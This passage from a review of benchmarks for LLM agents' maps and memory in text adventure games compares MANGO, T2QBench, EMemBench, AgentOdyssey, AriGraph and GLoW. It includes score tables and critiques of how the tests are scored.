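| Claude Instant | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| RWKV (14 billion parameters) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Partial credit probably explains why RWKV, an open model, scored about 0.2 on destinations and almost 0 on routes. The scores for the two weakest models, Llama 2 and RWKV, are also less reliable, because Ding and colleagues scored only answers in the required format. Both models got the format wrong on more than 80% of route questions.

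The student authors answered 61 of the questions themselves. They got every destination right and scored 0.82 on routes, although the main text of the paper describes human answers as perfect. They spent an average of 15 minutes on each destination question and 30 minutes on each route question, and all of them took notes or drew maps.

Ding and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did worse on larger maps, longer routes, and routes with more reversed moves. It did better in games with longer room descriptions, perhaps because more text makes rooms easier to tell apart. They tested each factor separately, and large maps also tend to have long routes, so it isn't clear which factor matters most.

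They also report that confusing room names lowered scores, but their measure of confusion is doubtful. They base a room's confusion score on the *largest* difference between its name and any other name in the game. Almost every room's name shares no words with at least one other name, so almost every room gets the maximum score. The sum of these confusion scores is roughly the number of rooms, which makes it another measure of map size.

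One test of whether maps help with play used 284 positions from the walkthroughs in which the best action was a move. In one condition, the prompt included directions to nearby locations. The results for each game add up to 149 correct choices for GPT-4 without the directions and 205 with them, and 62 and 92 for GPT-3.5. This is a large gain, but knowledge of the map may not explain all of it. The right answer was always a move, and listing directions in the prompt could make a model more likely to choose a move over another action, such as throwing an egg at a tree.

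### How one wrong edge spreads

Ding and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write down the map first, so that an ordinary search program could answer the questions. When GPT-3.5 wrote one edge at a time, after seeing five examples, 70.5% of its edges were correct. When it wrote all the edges at once from the whole walkthrough, accuracy fell to 6.3%. Each edge starts in the room where the previous one ended, so one mistake makes the following edges wrong.

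One mistake can spoil many answers even when every later edge is right. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such errors stay hidden. In the small map below, adapted from the paper's example, room G is south of E, but the agent has recorded it as east. Room J is west of E, but the agent has recorded it as south.

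```
True map                  Recorded map

     B ── C ── D          B ── C ── D and I
     │                    │         │
J ── E    I               E ── G ── H
     │    │               │
     G ── H               J
```

After the mistake at G, the agent correctly records that H is east of G and I is north of H. A conflict appears only when room I lands on the same square as D, two moves after the error. Zhang and colleagues call this a *delayed* conflict. The mistake about J is a *silent* error, because it contradicts nothing on the recorded map. If the agent now corrects G to south, E has two exits labelled south. An agent that judges repairs by the number of conflicts might undo this correct repair because it creates a new one.

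Suppose only the edge from E to G is wrong. Six of the seven edges are then right, so the map has an F1 of 0.86. But every route between one of the rooms B, C, D, E and J and one of the rooms G, H and I uses the wrong edge, so an agent with this map would get 30 of the 56 possible route questions wrong. If only the edge to J is wrong, F1 is the same but the agent would get just 14 questions wrong. In a map of $n$ rooms without loops, a wrong edge that separates $k$ rooms from the rest affects $2k(n-k)$ of the $n(n-1)$ routes. Errors near the middle of a map therefore affect the most routes, but F1 counts every wrong edge equally.

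### Finding and repairing wrong edges

Zhang and colleagues built a program that looks for such conflicts and has a language model repair them. It looks for two rooms in the same position, two exits from one room with the same direction, and one name for two different places. They revised the work with newer models for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The program logs every change to the map, with the edges added or removed, the observation that led to the change and the model's reasoning at the time. The model can look up an old step, compare two versions of the map or go back to an earlier one. To find the cause of the conflict between D and I, the program follows the paths to both rooms back to the last point they share, B. Any of the six edges after B on these paths could be wrong.

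It then ranks these edges by the sum of three counts: the rooms beyond the edge, the conflicts that involve it, and the conflicting paths that use it. In the example, the edge from B to E would rank first because the most rooms lie beyond it, and the wrong edge from E to G would come second.

The test data is a cleaned version of MANGO. It includes 14 movement commands, among them the compass directions, "up", "down" and "enter", and leaves out the rest, such as "pray". It also leaves out edges that contradicted each other and edges from a room to itself. These changes reduced the number of edges from 1,673 to 1,513.

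Some of the edges they removed as errors are features of the games. One of their examples is the Carousel Room in Zork II, which has two edges labelled north, to the Marble Hall and the Topiary. The room spins, so going north can lead to either. In another, "down" leads from a ledge to a ford, and "north" leads from the ford back to the ledge. This breaks the rule that opposite directions undo each other, as text adventures often do. Removing these edges makes the dataset easier to check for contradictions, but it also removes part of what makes Textual-SLAM hard.

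GPT-4.1 then built a map of each game from the cleaned walkthroughs. Its maps of 42 of the 53 games contained conflicts, 534 in total. Three newer models tried to repair these maps, first without help, then with the ranking, and then with both the ranking and the log. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that deletes every edge involved in a conflict.

| Repair method | Conflicts left (534 at the start) | Correct edges lost |
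|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no help | 609 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, ranking | 396 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5, ranking and log | 458 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no help | 874 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ranking | 827 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ranking and log | 625 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, no help | 841 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranking | 572 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranking and log | 837 | 51 |
| Delete every conflicting edge | 98 | 56 |

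Every model did better with the ranking and the log than without them, but only GPT-5.5 ended with fewer conflicts than it started with. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a language model when it is important to keep the correct parts of the map. Their results only weakly support this, because every model setup that lost fewer correct edges than the deletion rule also left the maps with more conflicts than before. The number of conflicts is also a poor measure of a map's quality, since an empty map has none.

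The ranking worked much better on artificial maps of 60 rooms. With four misplaced rooms in each map, GPT-4.1 removed all the conflicts in 50% of maps without help and in 95% with the ranking. But with eight wrong directions in each map, it succeeded in 70% of maps without help and only 25% with both the ranking and the log.

The system was also tested on two chapters of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where a person had mapped 35 places and 34 connections. Repairing the system's map raised the share of these connections it found from 32% to 88%, but the repaired map had 143 places, about four times as many as the person's. When each real place could match only one place on the system's map, F1 for places fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while F1 for connections rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

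### Newer models

MANGO's leaderboard dates from March 2024 and lists only the six original models, so its scores are not a guide to current ones. GPT-4 read at most 70 steps of each game in that test. The whole Zork I walkthrough has 396 steps and should be under 30,000 tokens, which current models can easily read at once. A new test would also have to account for MANGO's maps and questions having been public for more than two years. T2QBench, one of the quizzes in the next section, tests the agent on directions and connections after it has explored for itself.

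The closest recent evidence comes from a study that used generated buildings instead of text adventure games. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models explore buildings with several rooms and asked them to write out a map of the objects after every step. One version described the buildings in text, with phrases such as "chair is front-left and near", and another used images.

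In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on spatial questions when it received a record of an exploration, and 46.0% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple scripted explorers covered the buildings in about 9 steps, while the models took at least 14 and didn't end up with better maps. These results suggest that tests like MANGO, which give the model a good walkthrough, overstate how well it would map a game it was playing.

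The models' maps also got worse over time, as positions they had recorded correctly became wrong later. When the researchers moved or turned some objects after the first exploration, the models often kept the old positions even after observing the new ones. This happened in the text version too, though less severely than with images.

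## Quizzes on what an agent learned while playing

Scoring a graph requires the agent to write down everything it knows in a fixed format. A researcher can also ask the agent about one fact at a time. The triple (leaflet, in, mailbox) can become "Where is the leaflet?" or "Is the leaflet in the mailbox?", and it already contains the answer. In 2026 several groups built quizzes this way and gave them to agents that had just finished playing. Most questions about the world test the agent's record of the world's state, which this section calls its world model. Other questions test the agent's memory of events or its knowledge of the rules.

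The main difficulty in grading the quizzes fairly is that each agent plays differently and so has a chance to learn different facts.

### How T2QBench chooses tasks and questions

Liu and colleagues compared in-context history with the memory systems Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM on a benchmark named T2QBench. It has 30 games generated with TextWorld, ten at each of three difficulty levels. The easy games have 3 to 5 rooms, and the hard ones have 16 to 20 rooms and about 30 objects. The generator locks 40% of the doors or containers and adds some useless objects and keys.

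An agent with a single goal has no reason to look into rooms that don't help it. Liu and colleagues therefore give it several tasks in each game, chosen so that together they lead through the whole world:

1. List every room and object that the player can reach.
2. For each of them, create a task that requires it, together with a walkthrough.
3. Record what each walkthrough passes through or uses. "Fetch the apple" might lead through the living room and the bedroom and require opening a chest, so it covers all three.
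4. Pick the task that adds the most to what the chosen tasks already cover. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms.
5. Repeat until the tasks cover the whole list.

This produced 224 tasks, most of them short, with walkthroughs averaging four to six commands. Each task restarts the same world with a new goal. The tasks cover the world only if the agent roughly follows the walkthrough, because an agent that gets lost in the second room never sees the rest.

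After the tasks comes the quiz. It has 1,967 questions over all the games, and the published percentages imply these counts for the five types:

- **Location** (611 questions): where an object is.
- **Connectivity** (422): whether the player can get from one place to another.
- **Direction** (405): which way one place lies from another.
- **Property** (359): whether a door or container is open, closed or locked.
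- **Matching** (170): which key fits which lock.

Every question has *prerequisites*, the minimum an agent must have done to be able to know the answer. To know that an apple is in the kitchen, the agent must have reached the kitchen. To know that a box is locked, it must have tried to open it. A program checks the prerequisites against the log of the agent's play. If the agent has met them, the right answer is the fact itself. If not, the right answer is "non-answerable". This test is a practical version of the knowable state, but it is slightly stricter on the agent than the theory, because an agent that walked through the kitchen without paying attention is still expected to know where the apple is.

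The quiz prompt asks about the *initial* state of the game. If the agent carried the apple from the kitchen to the bedroom, the correct location is still the kitchen, and a door it unlocked still counts as locked. T2QBench therefore tests whether an agent learned how the world was set up, but not whether it tracks changes to it. Some wrong answers may come from agents that describe the world as they left it.

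### Task success and quiz scores

These are the percentages of tasks completed and questions answered correctly. The first four agents used in-context history:

| Agent | Tasks | Quiz | Location | Connectivity | Direction | Matching | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
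| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |
| Qwen3-32B with A-MEM | 18.30 | 60.29 | 61.05 | 71.33 | 66.67 | 44.12 | 46.52 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest quiz score of the four models with in-context history. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks and scored eight points higher on the quiz. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the best quiz score of any agent but tied for the fewest tasks completed.

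Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent can reach a goal without learning much about its world, and that it can know the world well but plan badly. They also point to GLM-4.6, which completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, though its quiz score changed little.

They conclude that memory modules didn't reliably help. With all three models that they tested with both in-context history and memory modules, agents completed the most tasks using in-context history. Only A-MEM ever beat it on the quiz, by 0.3 points with DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.7 with Qwen3-32B. They suggest that the modules' summaries leave out details needed for the quiz. They also conclude that too little exploration holds agents back more than poor retrieval does.

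That last conclusion doesn't follow easily from the quiz. Its main support is the low score on property questions, which an agent can often answer only after trying a door or a box. But under the answerability rule, an agent that never tried the box can still get full credit by saying so. Liu and colleagues report that the models did badly on property questions both with and without the evidence, so the models often recalled the evidence wrongly or gave definite answers about things they had never checked.

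### Whether exploring less raises the score

The answerability rule may also explain the gap between tasks and quiz scores. An agent that explores less gets more questions whose right answer is "non-answerable". An agent that never left the first room and answered "non-answerable" to everything would score close to 100%.

Write $u$ for the share of questions that are unanswerable for a given agent, $n$ for its accuracy on those, and $k$ for its accuracy on the rest. Then

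$$\text{quiz score} = u\,n + (1 - u)\,k$$

Suppose two agents are equally good at both kinds of question, with $n = 0.7$ and $k = 0.5$. If 20% of the questions are unanswerable for the agent that explored more and 60% for the other, they score 0.54 and 0.62 respectively. These numbers are invented, but the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, even though the two agents remember equally well.

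Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that the mix of correct facts and correct "non-answerable" replies varies a lot between models. They write that the agents had often not visited the places involved in direction and connectivity questions, and that models could frequently get these questions right by answering "non-answerable". Qwen3-32B is furthest ahead on these two types. By the counts above, it got roughly 165 more questions right than GPT-5.1, about 130 of them on direction or connectivity. The two models are within a point of each other on location and matching.

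The paper doesn't rule out this explanation, because it doesn't report how many questions were unanswerable for each model or what an agent would score by always answering "non-answerable". The memory comparison has the same weakness, since agents with memory modules completed fewer tasks and so probably saw less. The steady quiz scores at higher difficulty could also come partly from agents seeing a smaller share of the larger worlds.

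The easy games are better evidence for Liu and colleagues' reading. GLM-4.6 completed every task in them, so it had probably seen most of each world, yet its quiz score was still close to its overall 52%. Finishing the tasks evidently didn't require remembering much. The claim that Qwen3-32B, the weaker player, knows more than GPT-5.1 is doubtful.

It's reasonable to give an agent credit for recognising that it hasn't seen something. The problem is adding that credit to a score for remembering facts when each agent faces a different mixture of questions. Reporting $u$, $n$ and $k$ separately would solve most of this, as would comparing two agents only on the questions that both could answer.

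### EMemBench

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quizzes agents on classic text adventures instead of generated ones. It uses 15 Jericho games, including all three Zorks, and the visual survival game Crafter. The agent plays for up to 200 steps while a program logs each command, the game's reply, the location, the inventory and the score. The program then fills in question templates from the log, computes the answers and rewords the questions for variety. This produces a new quiz of about 80 questions for every game played.

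The 39 templates for text games fall into six groups by the skill they need. For a seventh group, "adversarial", the program fills one of the same templates with something that never happened, and the right answer is "not answerable". The examples below fill the templates with things from Zork I. The scores are percentages over all 15 games:

| Skill | Example | GPT-5.1, in-context | Qwen3-32B, A-MEM | People, with transcript | People, from memory |
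|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | At which step did you first gain the leaflet? | 76.7 | 66.9 | 80.6 | 14.1 |
| Multi-hop | What did you do two steps after first gaining the leaflet? | 35.7 | 28.1 | 59.4 | 9.8 |
| Induction | How many different places did you visit in steps 1 to 50? | 30.7 | 27.7 | 53.9 | 19.9 |
| Spatial | How long is the shortest path between where you were at steps 5 and 40? | 34.5 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 16.5 |
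| Temporal | Had you been to the Forest before you first entered the Kitchen? | 54.1 | 53.1 | 76.0 | 49.1 |
| Logical | Did you have the lantern at step 40? | 57.6 | 57.5 | 47.4 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial | When did you first gain the sword? (never taken) | 46.9 | 81.6 | 74.3 | 41.8 |
| Overall | | 49.7 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 23.2 |

The best overall score is 51.9%. GPT-5.1 with the same memory module got 49.9%. When Li and colleagues repeated some runs with other random seeds, GPT-5.1's scores on text games had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the gap between 49.7% and 51.9% is too small to mean much.

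They name induction and spatial questions as the hardest. That holds for the visual game, where no system scored above 24.3% on spatial questions or 20.2% on induction. In the text games, however, multi-hop questions were harder than spatial ones for 11 of the 12 systems. Multi-hop questions require finding one step in the log and counting forward from it, so an agent that misses that step has no starting point for the count. In one published example, the log contains both the relevant step and the command two steps later, but the agent replied that the question couldn't be answered.

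The memory modules gained most of their points on adversarial questions. With Mem0, GPT-5.1 got 92.1% of these right but only 8.7% of the multi-hop questions. A system that retrieves very little will often answer that something didn't happen, which is correct on adversarial questions. In a simple average of the other six skills, GPT-5.1 with in-context history scores 48.2% and Qwen3-32B with A-MEM scores 46.1%, the reverse of their order when adversarial questions are included. A-MEM still helped Qwen3-32B, which averages 42.7% on those six skills without it.

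Li and colleagues report an F1 score to guard against this effect. Precision is computed over the questions the system tried to answer, and recall over those that had an answer. GPT-5.1 with in-context history has the highest F1, at 48.3. The generator sets the number of false-premise questions in a quiz, so, unlike in T2QBench, an agent can't get more of them by staying in one place.

An agent can still get an easier quiz by stopping early. Agents with Mem0 averaged 44.4% on games that ended before the 200-step limit and 29.2% on those that reached it. Li and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every question is about the first 50 steps. GPT-5.1 with in-context history got 49.3%, almost the same as in the original version, although its induction score rose by ten points and its logical score fell by fourteen.

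### What the human scores mean

Eleven people played the text games for about 40 minutes at a time and took a quiz on their own play. They answered first from memory and then with the transcript that the in-context model would receive. They had 60 seconds per question. When Li and colleagues allowed 180 seconds on five of the games, people scored 71.6% with the transcript, while their score from memory hardly changed, at 25.1%.

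The score with the transcript is the more useful comparison because it shows how many questions a careful reader can answer when the evidence is there. GPT-5.1 was close to people on single-hop questions, ahead on logical ones, and more than 20 points behind on multi-hop, induction, spatial and temporal questions. The comparison is approximate because people and models played different games, and the human quizzes leave out seven templates that depend on the reasons an agent writes before each command.

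The 23.2% that people scored from memory is weak evidence of how well they understand a game's world, since few players know at which step they picked up a leaflet. The participants skipped 51.1% of the questions and got 48.0% of the rest right. None of the 39 templates covers an object's current location, which a player would need to remember about the lantern. EMemBench mostly tests memory of the log, and only a few of its questions, such as those about paths and the inventory, correspond to facts in a knowledge graph.

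Besides the game's own text, the agents also get a prompt before each command that lists the current location and a set of valid actions. The people in the study had similar help on their screens. In one printed log, three maze rooms have separate names, such as "Alike_Maze_3", though the game's text calls each of them "Maze". An agent given these names doesn't have to work out whether it has been in a room before, which removes much of the difficulty of mapping a text adventure.

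### One history for every system

Questions about an agent's own play test everything the agent does, including what it chose to look at and write down. They are poor for comparing memory systems, because each system answers different questions. Li and colleagues therefore added a second setting in which every system answered the same questions about fixed logs. GPT-4.1, which isn't one of the tested models, produced the logs by playing each of the 15 games once.

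With GPT-5.1, in-context history scored higher on the fixed logs than on games it played itself, while LangMem and A-MEM scored higher on their own games. In-context history and A-MEM scored about the same on their own games (49.7% and 49.9%), so in-context history must be ahead of A-MEM on the fixed logs.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed log favours a model that can read all of it and reconstruct the answer, whereas memory modules are built to store and organise notes during play. This is plausible, but the in-context agent also has its complete log when it answers questions about its own game. The histories may explain part of the gap, because the agents played differently with and without a memory module, and some games are easier to remember than others.

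An agent that does very little can score well on a quiz about its play because it has less to remember. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later test in generated text games, also quizzed agents on their own play. One GPT-5 agent, which retrieved old experiences and reflected on them at every step, picked up no objects in 500 steps and mostly repeated a few actions. It answered 72.9% of the questions correctly. A similar agent that kept its latest steps in the prompt instead of reflecting picked up 13 objects, got further in the game, and answered 46.5% correctly. Scores also vary between runs. The basic version of this agent played the same game three times and scored 61.4%, 70.9% and 84.0%.

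The gap between Li and colleagues' two settings therefore shows that the ranking of memory systems depends on whose play the questions are about, but not why. Having every system answer questions about every other system's games could separate the causes. If A-MEM's own games were easy, the other systems would also do well on questions about them.

### A later quiz with the same questions for everyone

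The newest models with published scores on T2QBench or EMemBench appear to be GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, both from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores above illustrate how the tests work but don't measure what current agents can do. *AgentOdyssey* came out in June 2026, but its quiz scores are for GPT-5 and smaller models. Zhang and colleagues give no quiz scores for their Claude Opus 4.6 agent, which made the most progress in the games but was still behind human players.

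Zhang and colleagues' quiz handles unseen facts in the opposite way to T2QBench. A language model generated the games, with invented objects, recipes and rules. The multiple-choice questions cover where objects can be found, how areas connect, how to craft things and how the world behaves, so they test the agent's predictions as well as its record of what it saw. The quiz has no answerability rule, so every agent gets the same questions about a game, whatever it saw while playing. Each agent answers them once before playing and once after. Zhang and colleagues discarded games in which models already did well before playing.

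| GPT-5 agent | World questions before | World questions after | Questions on its own play | Quest stages completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 33.9 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Last 5 steps in the prompt | 31.3 | 40.9 | 58.7 | 1 |
| Mem0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Full history in the prompt | 36.5 | 71.3 | 91.8 | 3 |

The score before play is a useful baseline because it measures how much an agent can get right by guessing or from general knowledge. The agent without memory stayed at its baseline, so the other agents' gains must come from what they kept in memory.

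Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between quiz scores and progress in the game. Among their 13 agents built on GPT-5, no agent scored higher on the world questions than one that completed more stages. But these results come from one game, in which no agent got past the third of 24 stages, while human players completed nine.

The scoring rules may explain part of the correlation in *AgentOdyssey* and part of the gap in T2QBench, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. In *AgentOdyssey*, an agent that explores less gets unseen facts wrong and also makes less progress, so its two scores fall together. In T2QBench, the same agent can get credit for facts it never saw. The correlation also doesn't show that knowledge caused the progress, since an agent can learn more about a game by getting further in it.

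The exception in *AgentOdyssey* was the agents that kept training on their own experience as they played. In a simpler game, the best one completed 7 of 17 stages, while its score on the world questions fell from 9.1% to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model's general ability to use language. If so, the quiz no longer measured what the agent had learned about the game, because the agent had partly lost the ability to answer questions.

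### What questions gain and lose compared with graphs

Questions avoid most of the naming problem, because an agent that answers yes or no, gives a number or picks from a list has little chance to write "open field" instead of West of House. The problem remains for free-text answers. EMemBench scores these with nearly the same formula as MANGO, based on the number of changed characters, but gives nothing to any answer that scores 0.5 or less. The name of a different place can therefore still earn most of the points if it is spelled similarly. In the human study, Li and colleagues report that one person who could consult the transcript lost points for answering "a maze of little twisting passages" instead of using the game's exact words.

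A question can also test knowledge that a set of triples can't hold. If the triple (knife, in, bedroom) is missing from an agent's graph, the agent may have searched the bedroom and found no knife, or may never have been there. *MAP* (2026) has agents map an environment before they start a task. It includes questions about rooms the agent has explored, such as whether there is a knife in the bedroom, and takes the answers from the game engine's internal state. A "not answerable" option also lets the agent report that it hasn't looked.

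The program that writes the questions has the log, so it can also write as many questions about places the agent left long ago as about the current room.

A quiz covers less than a graph, however. GPT-5.1 visited 11 of the 107 locations in Zork I before its EMemBench quiz, so the questions were about a tenth of the game's map. The 80 questions only sample the facts from that part, and the templates limit which facts can come up. A graph shows everything the agent chose to record, including a key that doesn't exist, which a quiz would reveal only if a question happened to be about it.

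Fixed templates can also affect the score directly. With three keys and one lock, a random guess is right a third of the time. A system trained on similar quizzes could learn which questions tend to be unanswerable. Li and colleagues note that future models could become familiar with their templates even though every log is new.

The main weakness of a quiz as a test of memory is that the question reminds the agent of the fact. "Is the grating in the clearing locked?" tells the agent that there is a grating, that it is in the clearing and that its lock matters. An agent might answer correctly by searching its transcript for the word "grating", yet walk past the grating with the right key during play because nothing in the game prompted it to look. To write out a graph, the agent has to include the grating unprompted, which is closer to what it has to do during play.

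## Graphs as the agent's own memory

In the tests so far, a graph was either the reference answer or the answer being scored. An agent can also keep a graph as its own memory and consult it before choosing a command. Researchers usually judge such a graph by how well the agent plays. In this section, "world model" means the agent's own record of the game's state, except for systems whose papers use the term differently.

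### Graphs for agents that learn by reward

The first agents with such notebooks were small neural networks that learned by trial and reward. *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced KG-DQN in 2018. After every command, KG-DQN updated its graph with OpenIE and a few rules, and used the graph to shorten the list of possible commands. A command got one point for each of its objects that was in the graph, and another if a path in the graph connected them. With (leaflet, in, mailbox) in the graph, "take leaflet from mailbox" scores 3, while "take sword from mailbox" scores 1 if the player has never seen a sword. The agent then chose mostly among the top-scoring commands. In TextWorld games with 10 or 20 rooms, it reached the highest reward more than 40% faster than the next-best agent.

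*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) applied the idea to Jericho with an agent named KG-A2C. One part of the agent's network used the graph as a description of the current state, and a *mask* blocked commands about objects missing from the graph, with some random exceptions.

An ablation study removed these parts and retrained the agent on Zork I to measure how much the graph helped. Every version reached about 34 points, including one with no graph. The versions with a graph learned only slightly faster.

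They also compared the agent with and without the mask on 28 games. By their count, the mask helped in 10 games and hurt in 6, but the scores in their table give 9 and 7, with 12 ties. The table lists 27 points for Zork I without the mask, which doesn't match the earlier finding of about 34. In *deephome*, the agent scored 1 point with the mask and 29.2 without it. If the extractor misses an object, the mask makes that object nearly unusable, and Q\*BERT's extractor did worst on *deephome*.

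Q\*BERT tests the value of a better knowledge graph more directly, because it kept most of KG-A2C's design but replaced OpenIE with a trained question-answering model. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that it learned faster than KG-A2C but finished with about the same score on seven of nine games. On Zork I it averaged 33.6 points, against 34 for KG-A2C.

They also report that better graph extraction went with better play. They cite *detective*, where extraction was good and Q\*BERT beat KG-A2C 246 to 208, and *ztuu*, where extraction was poor and it lost 5 to 6. But extraction was best in *pentari*, where Q\*BERT was slightly behind. Q\*BERT also used a different kind of network to read its graph, so even its faster learning may not come only from the better extractor.

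Both agents got stuck in Zork I's dark cellar, where a monster called a grue eats players who have no light. The game gives no points for taking the lantern, so the agents had little reason to learn to carry it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then added a reward for each triple the agent had not recorded before, and let the agent return to earlier states when it was stuck. Taking the lantern adds a new triple, so it now earned the agent a reward. The best score on Zork I rose from 35 to 41.6, and the agent got past the grue. When the agent could return to earlier states but got no reward for new triples, the best score was 32. The graph helped by showing when the agent had found something new, which a graph can do even if many of its triples are wrong.

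### AriGraph

Language models made it possible to build a notebook without training an extractor. Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024), in *AriGraph*, built an agent around GPT-4 that keeps its own graph while it plays, and published the work at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. On every turn the agent goes through these steps:

1. **Extract triples.** GPT-4 turns the latest observation into triples. After "take leaflet", its instructions call for (leaflet, is in, inventory).
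2. **Delete outdated triples.** The program collects the old triples about the same objects, and GPT-4 picks out those that the new ones replace, such as (leaflet, is in, mailbox). The prompt tells it to keep a triple when in doubt.
3. **Link facts to episodes.** The program saves the full text of the observation as an *episode* and links it to every triple that came from it.
4. **Search the graph.** A smaller model finds the triples closest in meaning to a query, then follows their links to neighbouring triples. The program also retrieves the episodes most closely linked to these triples.
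5. **Plan and act.** GPT-4 writes a list of sub-goals using the search results and the last few turns. A second prompt then picks a command from the list of valid actions.

To rank the episodes in step 4, the program uses

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n}{N} \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of triples that came from the episode and $n$ is how many of them the search found. An episode with 4 of its 8 triples found scores 1.04, and one with both of its 2 triples found scores 0.69. The logarithm favours observations that contained a lot of information. An episode with only one triple always scores 0, so a short reply such as the one about the leaflet could rank last even when it answers the query. The triple itself can still turn up in the search.

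Anokhin and colleagues tested the agent on three kinds of TextWorld games. In Treasure Hunt, each locker holds a key and a note about where to find the next locker. The basic game has 12 rooms and 4 keys, and the hardest has 36 rooms and 7 keys. In Cleaning, the player returns 11 misplaced objects to their proper places in a nine-room house. In Cooking, the player finds and follows a recipe, and any mistake ends the game.

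The rival agents used the same planner with another memory: the full history, a running summary, or retrieval of past observations. A score of 1 means a completed game, and each figure is the average of the best three of five runs:

| Memory | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Summary | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Retrieval | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
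| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph without episodes | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| AriGraph without exploration aid | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| AriGraph with Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

AriGraph also completed the 36-room Treasure Hunt. In the IJCAI version, Anokhin and colleagues added two more rivals, including Reflexion, which plays a game several times and writes notes on its failures. Reflexion was the only rival to finish Cooking, and it needed a second attempt.

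The rows without episodes show that episodes helped in Cooking and hurt in Cleaning. In Cooking, the agent needs the exact wording of a recipe that never changes, and it did much worse with only triples. The graph therefore worked partly as an index to pieces of the transcript. In Cleaning, the objects keep moving, so old observations mislead, and the agent did better without them. Full history, which keeps every outdated position, almost completely failed there.

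Nobody checked whether the graph was correct. Anokhin and colleagues write that comparing it with the game's true graph would be extremely difficult, largely because of the naming problem. They add that facts missing from the true graph can be useful. Instead, they measured how fast the graph grew and found that growth slowed once the agent knew its surroundings. Growth could slow in the same way even if the graph had every object's location wrong. Since TextWorld supplies the true graph, a program could have matched the object names and then checked at least their recorded locations.

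### GLoW and the memory of good attempts

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, describe an agent named GLoW that plays well without a graph. It plays the same game many times and stores whole *trajectories*, which are complete records of one attempt, ranked by the highest score reached. It works at two scales:

- **Across all attempts**, it keeps the five best trajectories. A language model reads them and lists important situations, each with the score reached from there and an estimate of how much more is possible. If several good attempts all died at the troll in Zork I, the cellar gets a high estimate. The agent chooses a promising situation and replays the stored commands to get back to it.
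- **From the chosen situation**, it makes three attempts of up to 50 steps. After each one, the model compares the attempts and notes which actions helped. It might note that taking the sword was useful although the game gave no points for it.

With GPT-4.1-mini and 1,000 steps per game, GLoW scored highest among language-model agents in seven of ten Jericho games. The table gives the best score reached, averaged over three runs, for six of them. ReAct, a standard design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each command, starts every attempt from scratch. ICRL puts up to ten earlier attempts into the prompt. IGE also returns to promising situations, but it stores only the situations, not the trajectories that led to them.

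| Game | ReAct | ICRL | IGE | GLoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 48.3 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 73.0 |
| *enchanter* | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| *deephome* | 11.0 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| *ludicorp* | 19.7 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 73.7 |
| *detective* | 113.3 | 233.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 |
| *pentari* | 30.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

XTX, which was trained with reinforcement learning for 800,000 steps, still had the highest score on Zork I, with 103.4. The ICLR 2026 version of *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that GLoW with stronger language models beat all earlier methods on four of six harder games.

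Removing the stored trajectories lowered GLoW's score on Zork I from 73.0 to 61.7. Also removing the analysis and the comparison of attempts lowered it to 51.3, about the same as ICRL's. The effects of single parts are less certain because scores varied a lot between the three runs. Removing only the comparison of attempts gave 70.0, with a spread of 13.6 points.

GLoW's new title replaced "world models" with "world memory", which is a better description because its notes record which places and actions led to points, but not where every object is now. An agent can therefore score well on Jericho with a memory that no knowledge graph test could grade.

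### What else changes when an agent gets a graph

When an agent with a graph beats one without it, the graph itself may not be the reason. The gain could come from the extractor, the store, the search or the text that a graph memory adds to the prompt, and many designs also change the planner. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes the prompt as the main way memory affects what a language agent does.

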